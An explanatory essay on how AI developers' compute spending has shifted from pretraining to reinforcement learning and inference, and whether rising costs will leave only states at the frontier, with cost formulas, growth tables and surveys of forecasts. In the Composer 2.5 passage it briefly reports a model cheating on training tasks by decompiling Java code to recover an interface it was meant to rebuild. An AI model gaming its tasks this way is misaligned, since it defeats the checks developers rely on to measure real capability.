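# The shift of AI compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference, and whether only states will afford the frontier

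## What AI compute is spent on, and why some expected only states to afford it

AI compute is the computing work needed to build and run AI models, or the chips that do that work. Developers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and get it from specialised chips housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Until about 2024 the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the developers that make them, advanced mainly because developers used far more FLOP to train each generation of models than the one before. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, put the cost of training a single frontier model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024.

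Some writers concluded from figures like these that companies would soon drop out and only states could pay for the next models. Developers have since moved growing shares of their compute to reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a later training stage, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards what scored well. Inference is the computation that a finished model performs while it answers. Whether the conclusion about states still holds depends on what each kind of spending buys and when developers have to pay for it.

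### The stages of a model's life

OpenAI's GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. It is convenient to follow because outsiders have estimated most of its costs.

Pretraining came first. A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a program feeds the model text, has it predict each next word or word fragment, measures the error, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over trillions of words. For GPT-4 this took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the essay *Slowdown After 2028*. At peak speed those chips could have finished in about a month, but real workloads run well below peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At a utilisation (the share of peak speed reached) of one third, the run would have taken about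 three months.

The chips wait because of how they work together. A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) describes how Nvidia and Microsoft did this for Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters. They ran several copies of the model on 4,480 chips, with each copy spread over 280 chips and each layer split across eight. The copies read different text at the same time and regularly have to combine their corrections to the model. A slow link anywhere holds up the rest, which is why developers have wanted all the chips for a pretraining run in one place, on very fast connections.

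In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the developer scores them. The scores may come from human raters, as they mostly did in GPT-4's day, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining and the later stages together make up the final training run, which produces a released model.

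Serving, which follows release, means running the model for customers. It is one kind of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, whoever pays for it. The word "inference" often causes confusion because people use it both for this type of computation and for the business of answering customers. A rollout is inference in the first sense but brings in no revenue. A developer can also use more inference on a single answer, by letting the model reason for longer or try several times, and this inference-time compute can improve the answer.

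All of this leaves out most of what a developer spends before release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the rest: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on), tests of ideas ahead of a big run, and models that are never released. Research compute includes all of these, plus the final runs and a company's internal use of its own models. They estimate that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The "cost of training" a model in a headline is nearly always the cost of the final run, and the developer has spent a good deal more.

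Denain and Wu turn FLOP into dollars with a formula that is simple enough to use by hand:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that two Chinese developers use Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. On this chip, a run of GPT-4's size needs about 22 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and costs $45 million at $2 an hour. At 10 percent utilisation, the same number of FLOP costs $112 million. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, with a lower range still in their appendix. A FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore costs more than a FLOP of pretraining, so comparing the two in FLOP will understate the cost of reinforcement learning.

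### Why the money goes out first

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that its final training run cost $40 million. The second figure is amortised, so it includes only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. Their method assumes that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value every year as better ones appear. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, the $800 million cluster would by then have been worth about $420 million. Under their formula, it would lose about $34 million more in value over three months of use, and energy would bring the total close to their $40 million.

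The amortised cost is the right one to use when asking whether a model paid for itself, since the chips go on to other work afterwards. The purchase price is a better guide to who can compete at all, as Cottier and colleagues note. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the usual $100 million figure for GPT-4 a mistake because it covers only three months' rent. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for so short a time, he argues, and the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. He estimates about $500 million, based on 25,000 chips at a dollar an hour each for two to three years.

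Developers pay for training before they can sell the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it seven months later, and reportedly reached revenue of $1 billion a year only in August 2023. A developer earns nothing from a half-trained model and loses its money if the run fails. Once the model is trained, each additional customer adds only the cost of serving, so Martens concludes that a developer has to spread the huge fixed cost of training over a very large market. Chips for serving also cost money up front, but a developer can add them roughly in step with demand and match each hour of their use to a sale.

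### The affordability argument

The claim that frontier AI will become too expensive for anyone but states, the affordability argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Greater capability requires ever larger single training runs.
2. The cost of the largest run multiplies every year.
3. A developer must pay for a run before the model earns anything.
4. Private capital has a ceiling.
5. So once a run costs more than that ceiling, only states will remain at the frontier.

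Few writers set out the whole chain. Most supply one or two of its links and leave the reader to add the others.

The belief in larger runs rested on scaling laws, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published between 2020 and 2022. Under these laws, a model's error falls predictably as its parameters, data and compute grow together, but each further step of improvement takes several times more compute than the last.

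Estimates of how fast training costs grow differ with the method and the year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found growth of a little over threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues, some of them also at Epoch AI, replaced that with a more careful estimate for frontier models alone, 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices, they got 2.5. The hardware figures in *Slowdown After 2028* imply a similar rate. The computing power of the leading training system rises about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, while a dollar buys 1.39 times more compute each year, so the system's cost grows about 2.55 times a year.

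There was much less agreement about the ceiling on private spending. Fortune (2024) wrote that the cost of training relative to the gains would at some point become "too much for any company to bear". *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without commercial success on a transformative scale, funding cannot keep up the pace beyond about 2029. CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, placed the ceiling much further off. It projected that private companies the size of today's large technology firms could pay, without government help, for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, a measure that also counts better algorithms. Public money would extend the growth beyond that.

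### What compounding does

Suppose the largest training run cost $100 million at the beginning of 2023, a popular figure for GPT-4, and that the cost grows 2.5 times a year. It would reach about $1 billion in mid-2025, $10 billion in early 2028 and $100 billion in mid-2030. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* uses the growth rates of Cottier and colleagues and projects similar costs, with $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. It considers the 2035 figure not very plausible.

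The growth rate decides nearly everything, as this table of waiting times from a $100 million start shows.

| Growth in cost per year | Years to $1 billion | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (low end, Cottier and colleagues) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2.9 times (high end, Cottier and colleagues) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 11.5 times (the trend Lohn and Musser priced) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

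The starting figure matters much less. If the first run really cost $200 million, every date at the 2.5 rate comes only nine months earlier. But counting the cluster's purchase price instead of its amortised cost makes the dates more than three years earlier, because for GPT-4 the purchase price was twenty times higher.

States have spending limits too. Suppose a government could spend ten times as much on a run as the richest company. If costs grew 2.5 times a year, only the government could afford the frontier for two and a half years, and then it couldn't either. Projections in which one model costs more than the whole economy therefore give little support to the claim that states will take over, since no state could pay that much. States could remain the only ones able to afford the frontier for long only if growth slowed once costs were beyond what companies can pay but still within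 what governments can.

### What the early forecasts rested on

Lohn and Musser, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, projected the cost of the largest training runs from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute they used had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They priced it at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is the work a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day. They calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have cost $1.65 million to train if every chip ran at full capacity, though they thought $4.6 million more accurate. Had the trend held, the largest run would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and $13.25 billion, as much as the whole search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023. In June 2026 its cost would have passed the entire output of the US economy. Even if a dollar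 bought twice as much compute every two years, that would have been delayed only until May 2027.

Lohn and Musser extended the trend line to show that it had to break within two to three years at the latest, not to predict that it would continue. They also gave a reason unrelated to budgets, which was that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years. They do remark that a $2 billion run was "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state", but they mostly ask governments to do things other than buy compute, such as training and attracting researchers and helping academics get access to large models that they cannot build. On cost, they worry that a few rich laboratories, public or private, would shut everyone else out.

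Lohn and Musser were right that the trend in training compute would break. GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days in 2022, less than a quarter of what the trend had implied for the end of 2021, and Epoch AI measured a doubling time of six months for the deep learning era as a whole. But they also expected progress to then rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and that did not happen. By 2024, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, developers were pretraining on systems of 100,000 chips that cost $4 to $5 billion each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That sum covers far more than one training run, but it is on the scale that Lohn and Musser compared with governments' largest scientific projects.

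Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, repeated the exercise in 2023 with slower growth, in a post titled "This can't go on(?)". Fortune reported his warning that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US economic output around the mid-2030s. The projection is based on cost alone and should be treated with caution, as the question mark in the title suggests. Events have not tested it, because its date is still years away. Compared with the Georgetown projection, it mainly shows how much the growth rate matters, since slower growth delayed the same implausible outcome by about a decade.

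Cottier and colleagues looked less far ahead. If the 2.4-fold growth continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They thought this might happen sooner, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already spoken of runs costing close to a billion dollars in 2024. People cite the paper to support the argument that only states will afford the frontier, but it does not reach that conclusion. It leaves "a handful of large companies and government institutions" at the frontier. Cottier and colleagues saw governments' interest as oversight. With few developers left, coordination on safety might get easier, but a few firms would hold a powerful technology under little public control.

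In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner comes closest to saying that the state will end up running frontier AI, though cost is not his main reason. His table of training clusters does seem to support the affordability argument. Costs rise tenfold every two years, from about $500 million for GPT-4's cluster to billions of dollars in 2024, tens of billions in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028, and over $1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 cluster would draw more than a fifth of US electricity production, and he writes of it, "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." But he also argues that companies can pay for nearly all of this, because revenue from each generation would fund the next, and a product that automated even a fraction of office work would cover the trillion. In 2024 he thought the main constraint on the largest clusters was finding power and land, rather than willingness to spend.

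Aschenbrenner makes his case for state control in a later chapter, *The Project*, where he predicts some form of government programme for AI more capable than humans by 2027 or 2028. He argues that private laboratories cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing their models, and that security alone makes a government project necessary. He adds that no chief executive should command what amounts to a decisive weapon, that commercial rivals will cut corners on safety, and that the United States must stay ahead of authoritarian powers. He mentions money only in passing, when he expects Congress to appropriate trillions. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the chapter as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, but Aschenbrenner describes a looser arrangement, a joint venture with the companies like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

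Some of his forecasts have held up better than others. For 2026 he projected a cluster equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The site that OpenAI and its partners planned for that year in Abilene, Texas, would equal about 1.1 million, based on figures in *Slowdown After 2028*. The last projection in his table looks too high. If the historical trend in AI supercomputers continues, Epoch AI projects that the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, a fifth of the cost and less than a tenth of the power he projected. He also expected the leading laboratories to merge, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still separate companies, each at least tripling its compute spending every year.

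Using newer data than Aschenbrenner had, Epoch AI estimates that a unified, publicly funded US project could reach a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 15,000 times GPT-4's, by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. The project would take a smaller share of national output than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Putting existing chips under one organisation would, by itself, bring progress forward by about a year. This is a different argument about cost, that a state could get there sooner, and it leaves open whether companies would eventually get there too.

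Among the writers usually cited for the affordability argument, those who discuss cost mostly claim only that very few can pay. The one who expects the state to take charge expects it mainly for security reasons. A change in how compute is used therefore matters mainly to the cost argument.

The shift to reinforcement learning and inference-time compute most directly challenges the cost argument's premise that single runs must keep growing, because both may offer other ways to improve capability. If they do, the cost of the largest run could stop multiplying at the old rate even while total spending keeps climbing. Whether developers must still spend long before they earn depends on where the compute goes. Customers pay for serving as it happens, but developers must fund rollouts and experiments before any sale, as they do pretraining. The limit on private capital can also change, since investors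 will put more money into a company with growing sales than into a plan. Work that developers can spread over several sites or many months also doesn't require anyone to finance one enormous cluster at once.

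## How reinforcement learning uses compute, and whether it has displaced pretraining

Until September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining a model as for all later stages combined, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That month OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. Ten months later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining.

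The affordability argument's first premise is that greater capability requires ever larger single runs. That premise fails if RL can replace larger pretraining runs. Whether RL can do so depends on what RL compute costs and how much capability developers continue to gain as they add more of it.

### The loop

Each turn of the RL loop begins with a task. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, trains its own models this way, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole process. A typical task is a short request to fix a bug, together with a copy of the codebase on a virtual machine where the model can run commands. Developers have to build most such tasks themselves, because there is no existing supply comparable to the internet's text. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that a mock-up of a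 commercial website, on which a model can practise placing orders, costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. The article also describes an automated pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes on GitHub.

The model then generates its rollouts, usually several for each task. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 48 maths problems at a time and had it attempt each one 16 times. An attempt could run to 14,336 tokens, or word fragments, so a batch could reach 11 million tokens. Coding rollouts can be far longer, and Cursor's now span hundreds of thousands of tokens each.

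Next, a program scores the attempts, in maths for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one. The model learns from how each attempt did against the others at the same task, a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = score − average score of all attempts at the task

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing and the developer has wasted the compute. If the model solves a task once in a hundred tries on average, all 16 attempts fail 85 percent of the time. With 512 attempts, they all fail less than 1 percent of the time, which is why hard tasks take so much generation.

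In the update step, the training program processes the rollouts again and changes the model's parameters so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable. It then sends the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next batch begins. Khatri and colleagues did this about 7,400 times in their longest run.

### Why RL leaves chips idle

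Chips spend most of their time in this loop on generation, where they have to wait for data from memory. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter thousands of times after fetching it. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every step. Developers run many rollouts side by side to use each parameter more times per fetch, but the chip must also store what it has computed about every rollout, and this eventually fills its memory.

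The update needs about three times as many FLOP as generation, because processing a token forwards takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, and working out the corrections takes roughly twice that. But generation can still take more chip time. Suppose the chips reach 25 percent of peak speed during updates and only 3 percent during generation. Each token then takes 33 units of chip time to generate and 12 to process in the update, so generation fills almost three quarters of the time, and utilisation for the whole loop is about 9 percent. Raising generation to 10 percent of peak would bring the whole loop to about 18 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since developers rarely publish real ones.

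Rollouts also differ in length, so in the simplest design every chip waits until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished. Many developers now let the generating chips work continuously and swap in new parameters partway through a rollout. Kourabi and Patel say this can double the number of updates in a given time. Khatri and colleagues compared it with an older way of overlapping generation and training and found that it reached about the same final score with less compute. But an outdated version of the model will have written part of each rollout, and the training program has to correct for the mismatch. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainers run at most eight updates ahead of the generating chips.

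In the cost formula that Denain and Wu use, lower utilisation makes a job more expensive. A job of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times GPT-4's pretraining, needs 56 million chip-hours on H800s at 25 percent utilisation, which costs $112 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10 percent, it needs 140 million chip-hours and costs $281 million.

The 10 percent figure is uncertain. It is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the 5 to 20 percent range that Denain and Wu assume for RL in their main text. Their appendix uses a lower range, with 1 percent as the 10th percentile and 10 percent as the 90th, and they do not explain the difference. At the midpoint of that lower range, about 3.2 percent, the same job would cost about $880 million. The midpoint of their pretraining range is about 23 percent, so a FLOP of RL costs either a little over twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining or about seven times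 as much, depending on which RL range is right.

Both figures assume that the developer rents the same chips for both jobs, but it can use different ones. A modest peak speed does little to slow generation on a chip with plenty of cheap memory, and Kourabi and Patel think this makes Amazon's Trainium chips attractive for RL. Generation can also run far from the chips that do the updates, so a developer can rent whatever capacity is cheapest.

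### How RL's share grew

OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out in April 2025. Khatri and colleagues report that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Neither company published totals, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the step from o1 to o3 might have raised RL compute from 1 percent to 10 percent of pretraining compute.

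The figures for Cursor's Composer models are second-hand. Digital Applied, an agency that writes about AI tools, reports that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and spent more compute on it than was used to pretrain the underlying model. The agency also quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson, who wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the pretrained model Cursor started from. For Composer 2.5, it cites an estimate by the online education company DataCamp.

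| Model | Date | Later-stage compute as a share of pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model before o1 | to September 2024 | about 1% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | DeepSeek, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | xAI's chart, cited by Ord |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
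| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | Digital Applied |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | about 300% | Robinson, quoted by Digital Applied (2026) |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | DataCamp, cited by Digital Applied |

The rows are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek counted chip-hours, 100,000 for RL, so its percentage accounts for low utilisation. The others refer to "compute" without specifying FLOP or chip time. Cursor's share includes extra pretraining on code, so RL alone accounts for less than the table shows.

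A high RL share can also reflect a small base model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead of pretraining its own base. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the model is probably smaller than rivals of similar ability. A developer that does a lot of RL on a small base model can report a much higher RL share than Google's 5 percent while using less compute in total than Google.

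The table also shows that labs divided their compute differently. In 2025, xAI reported using about as much on the later stages as on pretraining, while Google probably used a twentieth as much. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and above all Google made significant gains in that period from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI relied on RL most heavily, so most claims that RL displaced pretraining rest on OpenAI's record.

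### What more RL buys

Ord's essay is the best-known attempt to measure the return on RL compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart varies the RL compute, and the other varies the compute the model uses for each answer. A hundred times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this, showing scores rising from 26 to 88 percent across o1 and then o3 over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

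Ord then converts this into generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining than the last. Two earlier studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference to match a hundredfold increase in training. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, one GPT generation's worth of progress would take a million times more RL. Ord attributes this inefficiency to how little the model learns from each rollout. In pretraining it gets a correction at every token, whereas a rollout thousands of tokens long may yield a single score. He puts the information per FLOP at less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining provides.

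The slope rests on decent evidence, though most of it comes from one company and one kind of test. The million-fold figure is much less certain. One of the two studies behind the conversion used board games, and the calculation doubles the orders of magnitude, which doubles any error in them. If the true figure were 300 times more inference instead of 1,000, the answer would drop from a million to about 100,000. That would still be far too expensive, so his qualitative point holds.

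Epoch AI reached a much more favourable view a month earlier. It estimated that when reasoning models appeared, tripling the compute used after pretraining was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. The two accounts probably differ over which gains to credit to RL. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which customers or the developer pay for every time, and Ord counts the gain from those longer answers separately. Epoch AI was also describing the first increases from a very small base, and it cautions that its tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data.

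Khatri and colleagues tested the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters on maths problems with known answers, and measured how often it solved problems that they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the RL compute spent so far, C½ is the amount that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for their best method in one comparison, a run gets 90 percent of the possible gain at three times C½ and 99 percent at ten times. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, then extended the run to 100,000, and the later scores were close to the curve's prediction.

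So for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, RL runs into a ceiling that a developer can predict. Much of the paper is about what moves that ceiling. Doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent, and letting the model write longer answers also raised it. Using a larger model helped a great deal, and a bigger Llama 4 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

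Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a similar limit from another direction. They split the cost of generation into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

They used about 120,000 chip-hours on three small models to look for the best split at each compute budget. With a small budget, it is best to make few attempts per problem. The best number of attempts rises with the budget, then levels off. They tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, and nothing above 512 did better. On easy problems, extra attempts made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On hard ones, they produced rare successes that it could learn from. Once the model had learned all it could from a given set of problems, more attempts added nothing. They compare this to pretraining, where a bigger model needs more data to justify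 the compute it uses.

Cursor ran into the same limit. Its model learned to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and kept choosing harder ones during the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind of task, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The added tasks also gave the model more ways to cheat. In one case it decompiled Java code to recover an interface that it was supposed to reconstruct.

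Some of this work gives reason to think Ord is too pessimistic, though none of it sets out to answer him. His slopes describe the methods OpenAI used up to 2025, and methods change. Cursor now inserts short written hints at the point in a rollout where the model went wrong and trains it towards what it would have done with the hint. This is an attempt to fix the weakness Ord identifies, that a long rollout yields only one score. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also found that RL raised both the model's average score and its best score among several attempts. If RL mostly made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, as critics had argued, the best score should have stayed flat. But Cursor did not publish a curve against compute for its newer methods, so they can't be compared with Ord's factor of 10,000.

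In a smaller experiment in the same report, Cursor's researchers gave versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through an identical RL run. The better a version had become at predicting code, the higher it scored after RL. Together with the Llama result, this means that RL and pretraining are complements, so a developer that stops improving its base model gets less from each further unit of RL.

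### Why RL's growth has to slow

RL compute could grow quickly at first because it was a small part of the total. This table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total for a run if pretraining stays fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in the total over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
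| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together less than double total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had already scaled RL about a million times while at most doubling their training bill. Scaling it another million times would cost a million times more. His example is Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. To scale RL that much again, xAI would have to replace each chip with five data centres the size of the original and use five years of the world's electricity.

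RL compute grew so fast at first that the pace could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that later-stage compute could grow tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year. At that pace, it would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. The total compute of the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Once RL makes up most of a run, it can't grow much faster than that total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid phase to end within little more than a year.

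Low utilisation makes each FLOP of RL more expensive, so RL reaches the limit sooner. If a FLOP of RL costs between two and seven times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, spending on the two is equal when RL uses between 14 and 44 percent as many FLOP as pretraining.

Ord's first version, in October 2025, allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute beyond GPT-5. The later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for one or two. He concludes that using more compute per answer is the only way left to scale. This follows only if pretraining can't resume its growth, and he assumes that it had stalled.

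### Whether pretraining stopped growing

The case that reinforcement learning has displaced pretraining starts with GPT-5. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had taken about 100 times more training compute than the last. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch uses round numbers to explain why. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, new post-training methods could match that model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

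OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI offers several reasons why it did not. Rollouts from a larger model cost more, and so do the experiments needed to find out how to train it. Good tasks were scarce. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the public had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed RL as far as it could on a smaller model that it could release soon.

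The comparison covers final runs only. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship took a smaller run in 2025. This matters more for the affordability argument than the ranking of the two models, because it shows that the cost of staying at the frontier no longer tracked the cost of the largest run.

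Kourabi and Patel go further and say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so that later-stage training alone drove 18 months of progress. OpenAI has never confirmed this, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 notes in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. Even if it is true, OpenAI still pretrained GPT-4.5 in those months, though that model never became its mainstay. Developers also refresh an old base by continuing to pretrain it on newer or more specialised text. Meta used a trillion tokens for this in a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. But a company that builds three flagships on one base pays for the big pretraining run only once, and it can sell the first model while it trains the others.

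Scarce chips explain part of the pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's, would have tied up at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and the researcher called committing so many to one run "pretty irresponsible".

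This constraint has since eased. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could do that many runs every month. Those runs would total about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 10²⁷ run would take one site about two and a half months. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. For a while, then, developers added chips much faster than they enlarged their training runs.

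Outside OpenAI, the largest runs kept growing. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that was RL, as xAI's chart implies, Grok 4's pretraining was still some twelve times the size of GPT-4's. The two models came out about 2.3 years apart, so pretraining compute grew about threefold a year, slower than the long-run trend of fivefold a year for whole runs. For a time, the scale of pretraining also stopped determining which model was strongest. Epoch AI adds that the biggest models in this period were often not the best ones. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

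Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale the later stages of training, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch saw a risk that shortages of good pretraining data or RL tasks would hinder this.

The forecast held up. In March 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was training a new model at its Abilene site in Texas, according to *GPT 6*, a running log of statements about the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *GPT6正式发布* (2026), from the Chinese business site 财经网, reports that OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in the largest training run in the company's history.

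Other developers have also gone back to large pretraining runs. In May 2026 Cursor, whose models depend more on RL than any others in the table, announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. According to 华尔街见闻, SemiAnalysis told clients in July that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a far larger model codenamed Doug. A prolific leaker on X says that Doug is separate from GPT-6 and is OpenAI's biggest pretraining project yet, but this is still a rumour.

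None of these announcements includes a FLOP figure, but the chip count for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough estimate. If the 100,000 chips were only as fast as H800s and ran at 25 percent utilisation for 90 days, about as long as GPT-4's run took, they would have done about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine or ten times as much as GPT-4's pretraining. The chips in Texas are newer and faster, so the real figure is probably higher. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $430 million at $2 a chip-hour, and more at the prices of newer chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was more than twenty times the $430 million.

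## How spending more compute on each answer buys capability

A developer can also improve a trained model's results by letting it use more compute on each task, as OpenAI's o1 charts showed. The developer pays for a training run once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference-time compute on every task.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

The simplest method is to let the model reason longer before it answers. Each token of reasoning takes about as much compute as a token of the answer. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and the same answer after 15,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 16 cents. Scores tend to rise by a similar number of points each time the reasoning gets ten times longer, so each gain costs about ten times as much as the last.

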